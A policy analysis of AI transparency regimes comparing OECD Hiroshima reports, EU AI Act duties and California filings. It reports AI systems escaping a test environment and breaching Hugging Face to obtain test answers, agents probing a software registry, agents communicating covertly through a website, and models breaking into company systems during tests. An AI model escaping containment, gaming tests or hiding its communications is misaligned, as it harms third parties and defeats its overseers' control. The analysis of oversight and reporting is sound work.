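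The models of Grossman, Milgrom and Verrecchia assume that a company may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check what it discloses or the law punishes false claims. The OECD does not verify the substance of Hiroshima reports. If lying had no consequences, a company of quality 15 could claim a quality of 80 for the same 10 units that an honest report costs. Observers who suspected this would trust every report less, and honest companies would have less reason to file one.

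## What the published reports reveal

The Hiroshima reports contain a good deal about how companies organise their work on AI risk, but very little about how well that work succeeds. OpenAI's report, for example, discloses that the company has a team for insider threats, but not how many people can access the parameters of its unreleased models. Researchers have analysed reports from both rounds, but their analyses rely on the companies' own descriptions, which the OECD does not verify.

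### The OECD's analysis of the first round

The OECD published the first study, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks*, in September 2025. It compares answers across the questionnaire's seven themes in the 20 reports available by the end of May, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* sets out ten main findings.

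Risk assessment differed with company size. Larger technology firms concentrated on systemic risks, which could affect society as a whole, and had more advanced evaluation methods. Smaller developers looked at more specific risks and shared information directly in client contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Many organisations tested their systems with red-teaming or AI tools and combined numerical measures with expert judgement. They also used outside frameworks to classify risks, including the OECD's principles and the EU AI Act. Hersey's *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'* (2025) described this emphasis on EU law as an emerging trend in reports that otherwise varied widely.

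Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. For example, a developer might require tighter security once a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold requires tests of the model itself.

The OECD found that most organisations disclosed their use of AI through user policies or product design. Few had adopted provenance tools, which mark AI-generated content to show where it came from. Larger firms were piloting such tools, including watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials, which are records attached to a file that show how it was made.

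Organisations said they handle incidents through response plans, dedicated teams, board oversight and cooperation with others in the industry. The OECD also saw "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". That finding is hard to assess because the OECD had no earlier round of reports for comparison. Companies that volunteer for a transparency scheme are also likely to describe themselves as open. The same doubts apply to the OECD's findings that investment in safety is growing and, in its press release (OECD, 2025), that methods are "increasingly sophisticated". The reports are better evidence of what companies claimed to be doing in early 2025 than of any trend.

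### Twenty-four reports compared

Bogen and colleagues did their study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation. They read the same 20 reports and four later ones, from Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who helped design the framework, members of civil society groups, and staff at major developers and deployers.

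The survey had between 8 and 20 questions, depending on how well respondents knew the framework and whether their organisation had filed a report. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample is not representative. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The survey is therefore better evidence of how little known the framework is than of what the reports contain. The study's account of the contents depends mainly on the team's reading of the 24 reports.

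The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policies with material on particular models, and one was mainly about models. Eight organisations wrote as developers, six as deployers, and ten from a mixture of the two or some other standpoint. When describing its response to incidents, a developer may mean a dangerous flaw in a model, while a deployer may mean wrong answers from a customer-service chatbot. Their answers are hard to compare, even if both are complete.

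About a third of the organisations linked extensively to outside material, and about a third referred to their own earlier answers. Some used links to add detail to an answer, and others used them in place of one. Larger firms, which already had many public documents, tended to link heavily, while smaller ones more often wrote their answers in full. Bogen and colleagues point out that linked pages can change or disappear, which makes it hard to see how a company's practices have developed.

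The most serious omissions were results. Organisations described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would help readers judge them. Most also did not clearly distinguish practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting. A statement such as "our policy provides for outside review of high-risk systems" could be true of a company that has commissioned 50 reviews or one that has only just adopted the policy.

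Bogen and colleagues blame part of this on questions that companies could answer without giving details. On privacy, for example, companies generally confirmed that they had policies but gave little detail on how they obscured personal information in training data or stopped a model from revealing what users had typed into it.

The quality of the answers also depended on the type of organisation. Telecommunications operators and IT services firms methodically described their ethics committees, security procedures and legal reviews, but said little about risks specific to frontier models. Smaller developers often described their testing in detail but wrote little about governance. Some listed many technical standards, and others mixed useful answers with advertising.

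### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported on 15 April 2025, and the OECD's site gives publication times nine minutes apart. The two companies train similar models and answered the same questionnaire, but OpenAI's report has 30 pages and Anthropic's has 10.

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 33 of the 39 answers do little more than direct readers to other pages, nearly always on the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website. In OpenAI's report of the same name, most answers give a real explanation, and only four consist entirely of a reference to another answer. In one of those four, OpenAI responded to the OECD's question about research on AI safety and tools for evaluating risk by referring to an answer that was mostly about watermarks and content credentials.

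#### Risk thresholds

The OECD asked how each organisation defined and classified risks, including "unreasonable" ones. OpenAI answered that a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needs them before further development. The company also classifies risks as acceptable, requiring mitigation or unacceptable, and lists eight areas of concern, from privacy to attacks on public safety.

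OpenAI does not explain in this answer what a model must be able to do to receive either rating. Those criteria are in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. A particular model's results are in its system card, which describes the model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. The Hiroshima answer is a fair summary of a policy that was already public, with some extra material on how the company classifies ordinary business risks.

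Anthropic answers the same question in one sentence, which directs readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its hub. On the hub, Anthropic says that under its Responsible Scaling Policy it will add safeguards when models reach "certain capability thresholds". Readers must then find that policy to learn the thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has also changed since 2025. By August 2026, it included a table of capability thresholds as part of its recommendations for the whole industry. A reader who then followed the directions in the 2025 report could easily have mistaken the newer version for the one Anthropic originally reported.

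#### Incident handling

OpenAI reports that it logs significant incidents, investigates their root causes and records lessons for the relevant teams. It informs customers and partners directly, makes legally required disclosures and "occasionally" publishes a blog post. The report also links to OpenAI's accounts of influence operations and state-linked hackers that had misused its models.

Those accounts were already public. The description of internal record-keeping may have been newer to readers, since system cards mainly describe models rather than company procedures. But in these answers OpenAI does not define a "significant" incident, state how many it had recorded or describe any. It says only that it weighs transparency against security and confidentiality when deciding how much to disclose.

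Anthropic answers only "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks. It again refers readers to the hub when asked whether it documents its response to incidents. Its most informative answer on the subject is that it has signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.

#### Security

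The question on security has five parts, and OpenAI addresses all of them. Only people whose jobs require it have access to unreleased model weights, the parameters that a thief would need to copy the model. A board committee oversees the security programme, and outside auditors review the company's security at least once a year. For technical detail, OpenAI refers to its earlier blog post, which sets out six measures for protecting AI infrastructure.

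OpenAI does not give the auditors' findings or the number of people with access to the weights. It has good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of its defences would help an attacker, and the OECD tells reporting organisations to leave out confidential information. Still, outsiders cannot judge from the answer whether the security is good enough.

Anthropic responds to all five parts of the question by referring readers to two sections of its hub. One part asks whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. The report does not answer this directly, and the closest it comes is citing a hub section titled "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards".

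#### What a specialist would learn

Some of the most precise information in OpenAI's report came from documents the company had already published. For example, before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. The report cites the model's system card for these figures. It links to 12 system cards and related documents but gives no test scores itself. A newcomer would have found the report a useful guide to those documents, but a specialist who had already read them would have learned little.

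Anthropic's approach also has advantages. Its hub serves several voluntary commitments at once, including those that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul, and a company that maintains one text is less likely to contradict itself. But the OECD intended the reports to help readers compare companies, and a report that lists where to find information leaves readers to make the comparison themselves.

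According to the OECD's list, both companies reported again in 2026, Anthropic for the second quarter and OpenAI for the third. By then, they were publishing much more of this kind of information elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has sections on the three subjects compared here: risk tiers, critical safety incidents and security. It uses the terms "systemic risk" and "critical safety incident", which also appear in EU and Californian law, so OpenAI probably wrote it at least partly with legal duties in mind.

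Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found almost all of it meaningfully new and some of it alarming, and he thought Anthropic had revealed much that it did not have to. The length of a company's Hiroshima report therefore does not reliably indicate how open the company is elsewhere.

### Whether the largest developers give less detail

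Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny "may paradoxically provide less granular information" than they could, and rely on documents they manage themselves. Their own page counts are a simple first test of this.

| Type of organisation | Number of reports | Shortest (pages) | Median (pages) | Longest (pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 | 10 | 28 | 60 |
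| Other large organisations | 13 | 12 | 17 | 43 |
| Medium-sized and micro-enterprises | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 27 |

The frontier developers generally wrote longer reports than the others. Anthropic was the exception. Its report had fewer pages than those of every other large organisation and four of the six smaller ones.

Length is a crude measure of detail. Anthropic's report reached 10 pages with hardly any full answers, so other reports of 9 or 10 pages may also contain little, and long reports may be repetitive. Company size matters too. Bogen and colleagues counted 22 pages from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than 10 employees, and 23 from Amazon, which has vastly more AI systems to describe. MGOIT may well have given more detail about each system.

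The other evidence is mixed. Bogen and colleagues found that enterprise technology companies gave comprehensive, technical answers, while smaller developers left gaps in their accounts of their governance. The OECD found that larger firms used more advanced evaluation methods. Neither study scored how detailed each answer was, which would be the proper way to test the claim.

The claim fits Anthropic's 2025 report very well, and it fits OpenAI's where the company summarises a policy and leaves the important definitions to another document, but it looks wrong as a general rule about large companies. There is better support for the narrower claim that some frontier developers put less into their Hiroshima reports than they had already published elsewhere. This matters little to an expert who will follow the links, but it is a real disadvantage for a business customer trying to compare five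 suppliers in an afternoon.

### The defence of open questions

The first 24 organisations to report included a school, a consultancy, several telecommunications operators and the developers of some of the world's most capable models. Bogen and colleagues argue that a single rigid format could have been irrelevant to some, impossible for others to complete, or misleading. Data Privacy and AI, a small German consultancy, mostly supports other organisations' AI work, so it used its report to explain how it advises clients. It would have had to leave many fields blank on a strict form designed for model developers.

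Open-ended questions also allow for legitimate differences in how companies communicate. The OECD found that companies with consumer products often published system cards, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. A form that recognised only system cards would make business suppliers look secretive, even if their customers were well informed.

This freedom caused problems for the organisations reporting as well as for readers. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that deciding what to include and how to present it took time and could discourage companies from taking part. But asking for too much detail could drive away small firms, and Bogen and colleagues suggest a simpler "HAIP-lite" form for organisations with limited capacity.

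The defence is a convincing reason to ask different organisations different questions, but a much weaker reason to ask frontier developers vague ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do similar work, already test their models for similar dangers and have plenty of staff to write the answers. The OECD could ask them for results on a few common tests without asking a school for the same.

### What version 2.0 improved

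The OECD published its first two analyses of version 2.0 in late 2026, both covering the first 31 reports. In the first, published in November, it argued that combining tick-boxes with text had made practices easier to compare. The second, on agentic AI, shows what the new format can do.

Russo and Choi found that 20 of the 26 organisations that build or deploy agents had specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Sixteen described how their risk management dealt with agents over a system's life. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory available to an agent and the other systems it connects to.

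The last figure is the most revealing, because the harm an agent can do depends largely on its surroundings. The same model may be fairly harmless with access to a calculator and dangerous with access to a company's payment system. Some very small firms understood this. One micro-enterprise reported that it examined each AI tool for the connections it could reach and "what it could do without human action".

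These numbers would have been difficult to obtain from the first round, when the OECD asked no separate questions about agents. But each of the 26 organisations counts once, even though some had a handful of internal research agents and at least one had agentic features across thousands of product releases. An organisation may also have assessed the whole system without mentioning it.

Version 2.0 therefore cured some of the earlier faults only partly, and left others almost untouched.

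| Problem in the first round | Change in version 2.0 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Readers could not easily count practices | Reporters tick practices on a list | A tick may apply to one product or to all of them |
| Reporters wrote from different positions | They tick their roles | They can tick several roles and still choose what to cover |
| Reporters mixed plans with existing practice | They can tick "Not currently implemented" for controls on agents, and mention planned ways of telling users about AI | Most questions have no separate box for planned or piloted measures |
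| Few reporters gave results | They can name the metrics they use | The form has no field for scores |
| Links replaced answers | A tick is an answer in itself | Reporters can still fill a text box with a link |

The first of these remaining problems is that much of the form does not distinguish a practice used for one AI system from a practice used for all of them. In version 2.0, the OECD asks which information an organisation publishes "for any of your AI products". For security testing and privacy, organisations likewise tick what applies to "any" AI technology they develop or deploy. The share of organisations that report a practice may therefore be much higher than the share of AI systems it covers.

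The new questions are harder to evade on the three subjects in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports. There is now a box for organisations that require extra safeguards at specific levels of dangerous capability, alongside the new text question on unreasonable risk. Organisations that keep incident records must describe how they use them, and may add when they inform senior managers or outsiders. The security question has boxes for practices such as restricting access to important AI assets, screening staff and monitoring for suspicious activity. A company that answered as Anthropic did in 2025 would find it harder to avoid a direct statement, though it could still describe its security under "Other" and give a link.

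The OECD also met some of the requests that Bogen and colleagues had made four months before the launch. They wanted organisations to explain who makes decisions about high-risk systems and whether the board has oversight, and version 2.0 covers both. It largely leaves out the quantitative measurements they also suggested.

The redesign made comparisons over time harder, at least for now. Sixteen organisations reported in both rounds, but their 2025 answers were free text and their 2026 answers are partly ticked boxes. A company that ticked external red-teaming in 2026 without having mentioned it in 2025 may have started the practice, or may have reported an existing one because the form listed it. The mix of reporters also changed, with many more French firms and users of other companies' models, so differences between the two rounds as a whole are not evidence that practices improved. Readers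 will be able to compare most organisations' ticked answers across years only when second reports under version 2.0 arrive, probably from mid-2027, and only if the OECD does not change the main questions before then.

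## What a government learns from each, and when

A government can get a fair idea of how a company organises its safety work from a Hiroshima report without learning that the company is about to train a new model. The European Commission learns about the model when it receives an EU notification, but finds out very little about the safety work.

Developers of the largest models must do more than notify the EU. They must also keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see, covering the model's training compute, its release date and, for models with systemic risk, test results. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice also send the AI Office a safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on sale, a report on that model's risks. California has its own filings, most of which companies publish themselves.

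### Eight kinds of information

| Information | Hiroshima report | EU notification | EU's further duties | California filing | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model exists or is in training | Optional | Yes, usually before training | Yes | Usually only at release | Released models, and any others that companies choose to name |
| Training compute | Optional | Yes, as an estimate | Yes | No | Only what companies volunteer |
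| Planned release | Optional | Not necessarily | Release date | Release date, on the day | Usually nothing before release |
| Test results | Methods; results optional | Only if the developer contests the classification | Yes | Summaries of tests for catastrophic risk, from large developers | California summaries and voluntary publications |
| Security of the model's weights | General description | No | Yes | General description, from large developers | The general descriptions |
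| Company governance | Yes | No | Yes, in the safety framework | Yes, from large developers | Hiroshima reports and California frameworks |
| Use inside the company | Optional | No | Partly; the law's scope is in dispute | Regular risk summaries, from large developers | General policies, but not the California summaries |
| Incidents | How the company handles them; particular cases optional | No | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Whatever companies or victims disclose |

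Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example, would notify the Commission by 15 February 2027 that it was about to train a model with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could then plan to ask for test results in the summer, but it would not know whether Larkfield employed anyone to run the tests. An official reading a Hiroshima report from Larkfield might learn that a committee reviews every release and that outside testers attack each model before release, but not that a large training run was about to start.

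A notification is brief but useful, because the AI Office cannot request documents about a model it doesn't know exists. Once it knows about the model, it can obtain nearly everything in the table, in more detail than any Hiroshima report is likely to give. But it needs staff to read the documents, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would evaluate frontier models.

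The Hiroshima report adds little to what the EU can already demand from frontier developers. It adds more when a hospital or bank builds on another company's model, and it is more useful to governments outside the EU.

### Public and confidential information

Hiroshima reports are public, so a minister reads the same text as a journalist or a competitor. A company therefore has good reason not to mention an unreleased model or an unfixed security weakness. It can tell the AI Office about both, because the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information, but outsiders then cannot check what the company has told the office.

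Confidentiality also affects what each government can learn. The Canadian and Japanese governments can read OpenAI's Hiroshima reports, but they have no automatic right to see what OpenAI sends to the AI Office. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share such information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, and they want the United States to use this provision. They also criticise American state laws that prevent agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI.

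California also keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential and exempts them from its public-records law. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must report publicly on incidents each year, but only in anonymized, aggregated form.

### Event-driven notices and yearly reports

An EU notification is due within two weeks of a particular event, while a Hiroshima report is due only once a year. Suppose Larkfield filed a Hiroshima report on 15 January 2027, about two weeks before it completed its compute estimate. It would have to notify the Commission by 15 February, but its next Hiroshima report would not be due until January 2028, seven months after the model's release, though it could file sooner. If it waited until then and publication took three months, the report would appear in April 2028, 14 months after the notification.

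The three-month delay is realistic, since even the 2026 reports that the OECD labels as second-quarter, including Anthropic's, came out on 2 October. If the label refers to when the reports were filed, Anthropic submitted its report at least a month before 30 July, when it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. The report was therefore probably already out of date on this subject when it was published.

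A delay of this length matters little for a description of a company's ethics committee, which may not change from one year to the next, but it makes the report almost useless as a warning about a training run or a break-in.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but California's SB 53 does, and so does the EU's Code of Practice for companies that have signed it.

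| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
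| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| Hiroshima framework | Any | None |

The EU deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and the California deadlines start when it discovers the incident. A signatory of the EU code must update the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, the reports must include a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action. The Commission has published a reporting template and, according to act legal, does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

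California requires much less. Arnold and Llerena describe the reports under the existing state laws as little more than a date and a brief summary. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

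Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to settle difficult questions about deception and risk before it knows whether it must report, even though reporting is meant to help answer them. The objection is strong for a filing this short, because an unnecessary one would take little work. OpenAI has also called for updates to SB 53.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI meant to keep them in a test environment without internet access, but they got out and entered the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. The case is hard for both designs because much of it concerned an unreleased model and took place inside one company, yet it harmed another.

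#### Who was told, and how

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account of the breach on 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not know whose agent was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models were behind the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report and OpenAI had provided seven bullet points, judging by the headline of Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

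The OECD also recorded the breach, in an incident monitor separate from the Hiroshima framework. The entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026), is dated 21 July and has a summary written by AI.

Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a company blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

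Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, when they told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them directly of their incidents before these became public, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. The officials gave no dates. In OpenAI's case they presumably meant before its own announcement on 21 July, since Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier.

Benifei's complaint is therefore probably wrong about the Commission, but it may be right about the Parliament, whose members do not normally see what companies tell the AI Office in confidence. The officials had an interest in appearing well informed, and the claim about timing depends on their word. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September, confirms that OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office.

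It is harder to tell whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, assuming it applied. If OpenAI first connected its models with the break-in on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its announcement, the five days ended on 21 July. If OpenAI's own monitoring alerted it earlier, the deadline was earlier too.

#### What a Hiroshima report could have supplied

OpenAI described its test environments in its first Hiroshima report, 15 months before the breach. Asked when it tests in secure environments, it answered that "testing occurs in environments which meet high security standards", particularly for unreleased models. OpenAI's 2025 report lists restricted access, audit logs and monitoring among the safeguards. A government would have learned from this that OpenAI had a policy for this kind of test, but not how well the environment would contain a model trained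 to find weaknesses in software.

The OECD lists OpenAI's next report under the third quarter, so OpenAI may well have written it after the breach. Whether the report mentions the incident is unconfirmed, and the questionnaire did not require OpenAI to describe any particular incident. The OECD published the report on 2 October, 73 days after OpenAI's own announcement, so even a full account would have come too late to alert anyone.

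#### What the legal duties could have supplied

The Commission could have learned from a compute-triggered notification that the unreleased model existed, but only if OpenAI had planned to put it on the EU market. OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible as an internal research model that it never released, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so the Commission may not have received a notification about it. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe, so the Commission probably knew about that model and its compute. Knowing that either model existed, or how much compute it used, would not have helped the Commission judge the test environment.

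The duty to report incidents was much more relevant, though lawyers and legislators disagree about whether it applied. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this rule applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, argues that OpenAI had a duty to report the breach because Sol was already a released product. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the breach was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. An escape involving only unreleased models would be a harder case, and frontier companies usually have such models in testing.

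Arnold and Llerena doubt that California's rules required OpenAI to report the breach at all. It caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm, so the only category of reportable incident that could apply is the one for deception. The models may have deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. But it is difficult to show that the breach materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

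Arnold and Llerena also list what officials would need to know to learn from the breach: how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it alerted those affected. A full incident report under the EU code should cover several of these points, because it must include a timeline and a root cause. A California report could omit nearly all of them, and so could a fully completed Hiroshima report.

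#### Incidents that OpenAI did not report at first

The EU's rules still leave the developer to decide whether an incident is serious. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

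Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum to talk to each other. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, while TNW reported the Commission as saying that it had. Both may be accurate if OpenAI filed its report after Euractiv's article. TNW also notes that nobody had shown any measurable harm, and the code has no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behaviour that causes no harm. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading its duty to report narrowly.

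On 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents and access to models, so it did not have to rely on what OpenAI chose to send. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that article, reported that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient and had sent them requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests included questions about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI had written about all three in its 2025 Hiroshima report, but only in general terms and more than a year before the breach.

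## What happens when a report is false or missing

The AI Office can fine OpenAI for giving a false answer to a formal request. The OECD, which published OpenAI's description of its test environments, has no comparable power. It can ask the company for more information and remove the company's name from a web page.

Both designs begin with self-reporting. Under compute-triggered notification, a developer calculates its own training compute, and under the Hiroshima process it writes its own account of its safety work. Much therefore depends on what happens to a developer that files no report or a false one.

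### Removal from the HAIP Brand

An organisation that never files a Hiroshima report breaks no rule and loses only the listing it would have received. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including Hiroshima reporting. The penalty is small for a company like Meta, which rose to fourth place without filing.

An organisation that has filed can lose its place on the HAIP Brand page. The OECD gives four grounds for removal:

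- the organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year;
- it does not respond in time when the OECD asks for a further submission;
- it acted in a way that is out of line with its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

The OECD's rules for version 1 listed the same four grounds for removal, so they have applied to first-round reporters from the start. Removal is discretionary under both sets of rules. The OECD does not explain who would investigate a complaint, what evidence would be enough or whether the reporting organisation could reply. Since OECD staff check only that a report is complete, the OECD would probably have to learn of a falsehood from an employee, a journalist or a court case.

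Only the fourth ground concerns the truth of a report, and it would be hard to apply. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it tested unreleased models in secure environments, and in July 2026 its models escaped from one. A critic could argue that the company had acted inconsistently with its report. OpenAI could reply that the description was true at the time and that even a well-protected environment can fail.

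Checking the second ground requires only publication dates. Nine first-round organisations had no published second report on 30 November 2026, and six of them had published nothing for at least 18 months.

All nine old reports were still on the OECD's list. The OECD seems not to have withdrawn any first-round report, because the list still had 25 of them, the same number that CAIDP counted in May. It also does not appear to have announced any removal from the HAIP Brand, though it could have dropped a name from the brand page without announcing it or deleting the report. The OECD describes the brand as a sign that organisations report "regularly", but a reader of the list would have to check the dates to see which ones do.

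Removal would leave a company in the same position as one that never filed. An OECD announcement that the company had filed false information would hurt it more, but the OECD's rules don't mention such announcements.

### False statements under other laws

A Hiroshima report is a public statement by a company, so general laws against deception may apply to it even though the OECD cannot punish anyone. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and states have similar laws. A company that falsely reported that outside experts tested every model could violate these laws if the claim was likely to mislead customers and influence what they bought.

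States are already using consumer-protection law against AI developers. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, using a legal approach from New Mexico's case against Meta. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of harming minors through ChatGPT, not of filing a false safety report, so the case is only a partial precedent.

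Securities law protects investors rather than customers. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making false claims about their use of AI. They agreed to pay a combined $400,000. The commission relied on rules for investment advisers, but listed companies face a broader ban on misleading investors about important facts. Several companies that report under the Hiroshima process, including Microsoft and Amazon, are listed.

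Many reports are vague, which is a good defence under either kind of law. A prosecutor could disprove the claim "an outside firm tested this model in March" by asking the firm, but would find it much harder to disprove that a company takes a rigorous approach to testing. These laws may therefore give cautious companies another reason to write in general terms.

### What the European Commission can do

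Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, does not notify the Commission by its deadline of 15 February 2027, and releases its model in June without mentioning compute. The Commission may notice that the model performs about as well as others above 10^25 FLOP. Since 2 August 2026 it has had several ways to pursue its suspicion, which Cornelißen sets out by article of the AI Act:

1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information.
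2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, or have someone else do so, and demand access for the purpose.
3. Under Article 93, it can order the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.
4. Under Article 101, it can impose fines.

Before giving an order under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the developer. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). That channel may be its best chance of learning about a model a developer has concealed.

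The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. If Larkfield's turnover were €100 million, its maximum would be €15 million, or 15 per cent of turnover. The maximum can therefore be a much larger share of turnover for a small developer.

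Larkfield might make things worse when it replies. Suppose the Commission asks for the model's total training compute and Larkfield answers 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure is correct for pre-training, but it leaves out the compute used for synthetic data and later training, which took the total above the threshold. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, separately from any fine for failing to notify. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to check that their answers are accurate and have lawyers review them. An honest mistake carries less risk, because the Act allows these fines only for intentional or negligent failures.

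### The first requests for information

Published accounts give different dates for the Commission's first formal requests, but the dates can be reconciled. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates the requests to Monday 24 August 2026. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some later accounts, such as TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), give 1 September, the day the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing.

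Reports differ on how many companies received questions about security. MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. The Commission appears not to have published how many developers were in that second group, which is the most relevant to systemic risk.

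It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were in the first group. Zhang names both as recipients, but Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen noted in mid-September that the Commission had not confirmed a formal request to either company. Both had received requests by October.

The security questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. If a developer does not answer the Commission's first request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the developer for not responding.

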